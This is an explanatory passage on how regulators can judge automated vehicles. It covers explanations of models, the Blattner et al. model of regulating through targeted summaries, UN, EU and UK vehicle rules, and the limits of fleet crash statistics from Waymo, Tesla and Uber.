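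Even a complete explanation may not settle whether the decision was acceptable. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) separates two problems that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if nobody can follow its rules even with full access to them. It is nonintuitive if people can follow its rules but cannot tell by common sense whether those rules are reasonable.

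Even a clear, accurate explanation of why a car slows may not be enough for people to judge whether it should. If the explanation shows that the car slows for parked vans whose front wheels are turned outwards, most people would approve, because such a van may be about to pull out. If it shows that the car slows for white vans but not blue ones, most people would object. Common sense isn't enough to judge a car that slows for vans with a roof rack. Those vans may belong to tradespeople who often step out into the road, or a few of them may have happened to appear near hazards in the training data.

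Selbst and Barocas conclude that to judge a model, people need both an explanation of it and an account of how its developers built it, including the options they rejected and the constraints they faced. Investigators needed both in Tempe. They could see from the logs that the car had suppressed braking, but they needed Uber to tell them that this was meant to avoid false alarms. The same reasoning supports the request for the documents behind "Radar Saves Us". If the company kept such records, they are also easier to obtain than a readable version of an end-to-end policy's weights.

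### A regulator who sees only a summary

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, ask what a regulator should do if a company's algorithm is too complex to examine in full. They model the problem mathematically. The company chooses a decision rule f, which turns information x about a case into a number. If left alone, it would choose f_A, but the regulator would prefer f_P. The regulator cannot see all of f. She sees only its closest linear summary, using a short list S of variables:

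$$Ef = \arg\min_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - x_S'\beta)^2\big]$$

She has two options. She can ban every rule too complex for her to read completely, which leaves the company with a simple formula in the variables on the list. Or she can allow a complex rule and control only its summary. In that case the company gives her the summary she wants, β_P, and keeps its own preferences in everything the summary leaves out:

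$$\hat f(x) = x_S'\beta_P + \big(f_A(x) - x_S'\beta_A\big)$$

Here β_A is the summary of the rule the company would have chosen freely. If the two sides want different decisions in the same cases, allowing complexity is better for the regulator when

$$\min_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(f_A - f_P - x_S'\beta)^2\big] \;<\; \min_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(f_P - x_S'\beta)^2\big]$$

The left side of the condition measures how badly a short summary captures the disagreement between company and regulator, and the right side measures how badly a short formula captures the regulator's ideal rule. The condition could well hold for cars, because good driving is very hard to reduce to a short formula, while a disagreement about it may be easy to summarise.

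The choice of summary matters as much as the choice between the two options. Many explanation tools pick out the variables that best describe a model's overall behaviour, but Blattner and colleagues prove that the regulator does better with a summary of what the two sides disagree about.

In an invented example, a company wants its cars to pass parked vans at 30 km/h on wide streets and 20 km/h on narrow ones, and to go 2 km/h slower if a cyclist is near. The regulator agrees with the speeds for each street width but wants the cars to slow by 12 km/h for a cyclist. Half the streets are narrow, and a cyclist is near in a tenth of cases on both kinds of street. The regulator can see the average speed and the effect of one variable.

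| Policy | Average squared difference from the regulator's preferred speed |
|---|---|
| No regulation | 10 |
| A simple rule that uses only street width | 13 |
| A simple rule that uses only cyclists | 25 |
| A complex rule, with a summary about street width | 9 |
| A complex rule, with a summary about cyclists | 0 |

Street width explains most of the variation in the cars' speed, so a general-purpose explanation would report it. But the regulator doesn't disagree with the company about street width, and controlling it gains her almost nothing. Banning complex rules would leave her worse off than not regulating at all, because a one-variable rule can't account for both street width and cyclists.

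Blattner and colleagues then tested their results on US credit records. They built a lending model from more than 500 variables and imagined a regulator who wanted similar approval rates for minority and other applicants.

| Policy | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Complex model, no regulation | 4.5 |
| Simple model | 3.5 |
| Complex model, general-purpose summary | 0.9 |
| Complex model, summary of variables linked to group membership | Close to 0 |

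The simple model was also much worse at predicting who would repay. This supports Weinberger's view that insisting on simplicity can waste a good model, but it also supports explaining the model, as long as someone chooses the explanation for a purpose. To choose it, the regulator has to know where her priorities and the company's are likely to differ, so she first needs at least a rough idea of both objectives.

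Driving differs from the model in several ways. A planner chooses whole trajectories, not single numbers, and many explanations of driving policies are inaccurate, whereas the model assumes an accurate summary. The model also implies that the two sides need no regulation if they agree on the best decision in every case and differ only in which cases they care about, because a flexible rule can be right in all of them. Blattner and colleagues note that this result ignores the limits of finite data, which matter a great deal for driving because a policy may have seen too few unlit vans in training.

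### What vehicle rules ask for

Vehicle rules mostly require records and evidence of safety. UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in 2021 and covers automated lane keeping, forbids systems that cause reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. The car must also record when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over or starts an emergency manoeuvre. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Authorities audit how the manufacturer manages safety, test the vehicle and receive reports of safety problems on the road.

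Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It also provides for inspectors to investigate incidents in order to reduce future risk, not to assign blame.

The NTSB found in 2019 that the United States had no mandatory federal safety standards for automated driving systems, and that voluntary federal guidance gave no way to evaluate such systems. The Tesla and Waymo cases show how federal regulators have worked since then. Companies must report certain crashes, and those reports can lead to a defect investigation, which can end in a recall. The engineering analysis stage of an investigation usually takes up to 18 months, according to Electrek. Electrek also reports that NHTSA is separately investigating 58 incidents in which Tesla's FSD broke traffic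 rules, for example by running red lights.

These rules set a general standard, "careful and competent" driving, and leave the trade-offs to the company. They don't require a manufacturer to publish its reward function or to explain why its network chose a particular trajectory. Two careful and competent drivers behind the double-parked van may disagree about when to pull out. Someone at the company has to turn the standard into a limit on risk, and the public may never learn what that limit is.

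### Judging a fleet by its crashes

Waymo has published the best-known evidence that a fleet can be safer than human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for the company, compared 56.7 million driverless miles, recorded through January 2025, with human driving in the same four US cities. Crashes causing serious injury or death were 85% less frequent than the human benchmark, and those injuring pedestrians were 92% less frequent. The first figure is less certain than the second because serious crashes are rare.

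These differences are large, and no explanation of a single decision could provide comparable evidence that people are safer. However, Waymo's researchers chose the methods for the comparison, although others can check the crash reports they used. The results also cover the whole service, including its sensors, maps, remote assistants and choice of streets, so they do not show that a learned policy would be as safe without those other parts.

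A fleet's death rate is harder to assess than its injury rate. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. A company that updates its software every few weeks would have replaced the policy many times by then.

A good average can also hide a specific fault. The NTSB reports that before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit the Uber car. The fleet had also driven about 50,000 times along the route where the woman died. Nothing in that record would have suggested that the software could not recognise a person crossing away from a crosswalk.

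Overall safety can improve while some people become less safe. Suppose human drivers on certain streets injure 90 car occupants and 10 cyclists a year, and an automated fleet driving the same distance injures 30 occupants and 15 cyclists. Total injuries fall by 55%, but cyclists are 50% more likely to be hurt. A regulator who looked only at the total would approve the fleet, so fleet statistics need to include separate figures for each group of road users, as Waymo's comparison does.

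Crash counts leave out dangerous driving that hurts no one. The school-bus incident in Austin would not appear in any crash statistic, because no child was hit. Comparing the Waymo with the traffic around it would not have exposed the problem either, since five other vehicles also passed the bus.

The crash counts may also be incomplete. Tesla told investigators that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. If a company misses a third of its crashes, its crash rate will look a third lower than it is. Mileage can also be misleading, because drivers may use an assistance system mainly on easy roads and take over on hard ones. NHTSA has therefore asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode.

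Results alone also make it hard to tell a bad decision from bad luck. Blattner and colleagues make this point about fining companies for poor outcomes, and recommend combining such fines with explanations that a regulator can check before an algorithm is used. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries, according to the NTSB. The statistics count this as one injured pedestrian, but to decide whether the car should have been going more slowly, an investigator needs to know when it could first have detected the student, when it did, and how much risk its designers thought acceptable on that street.
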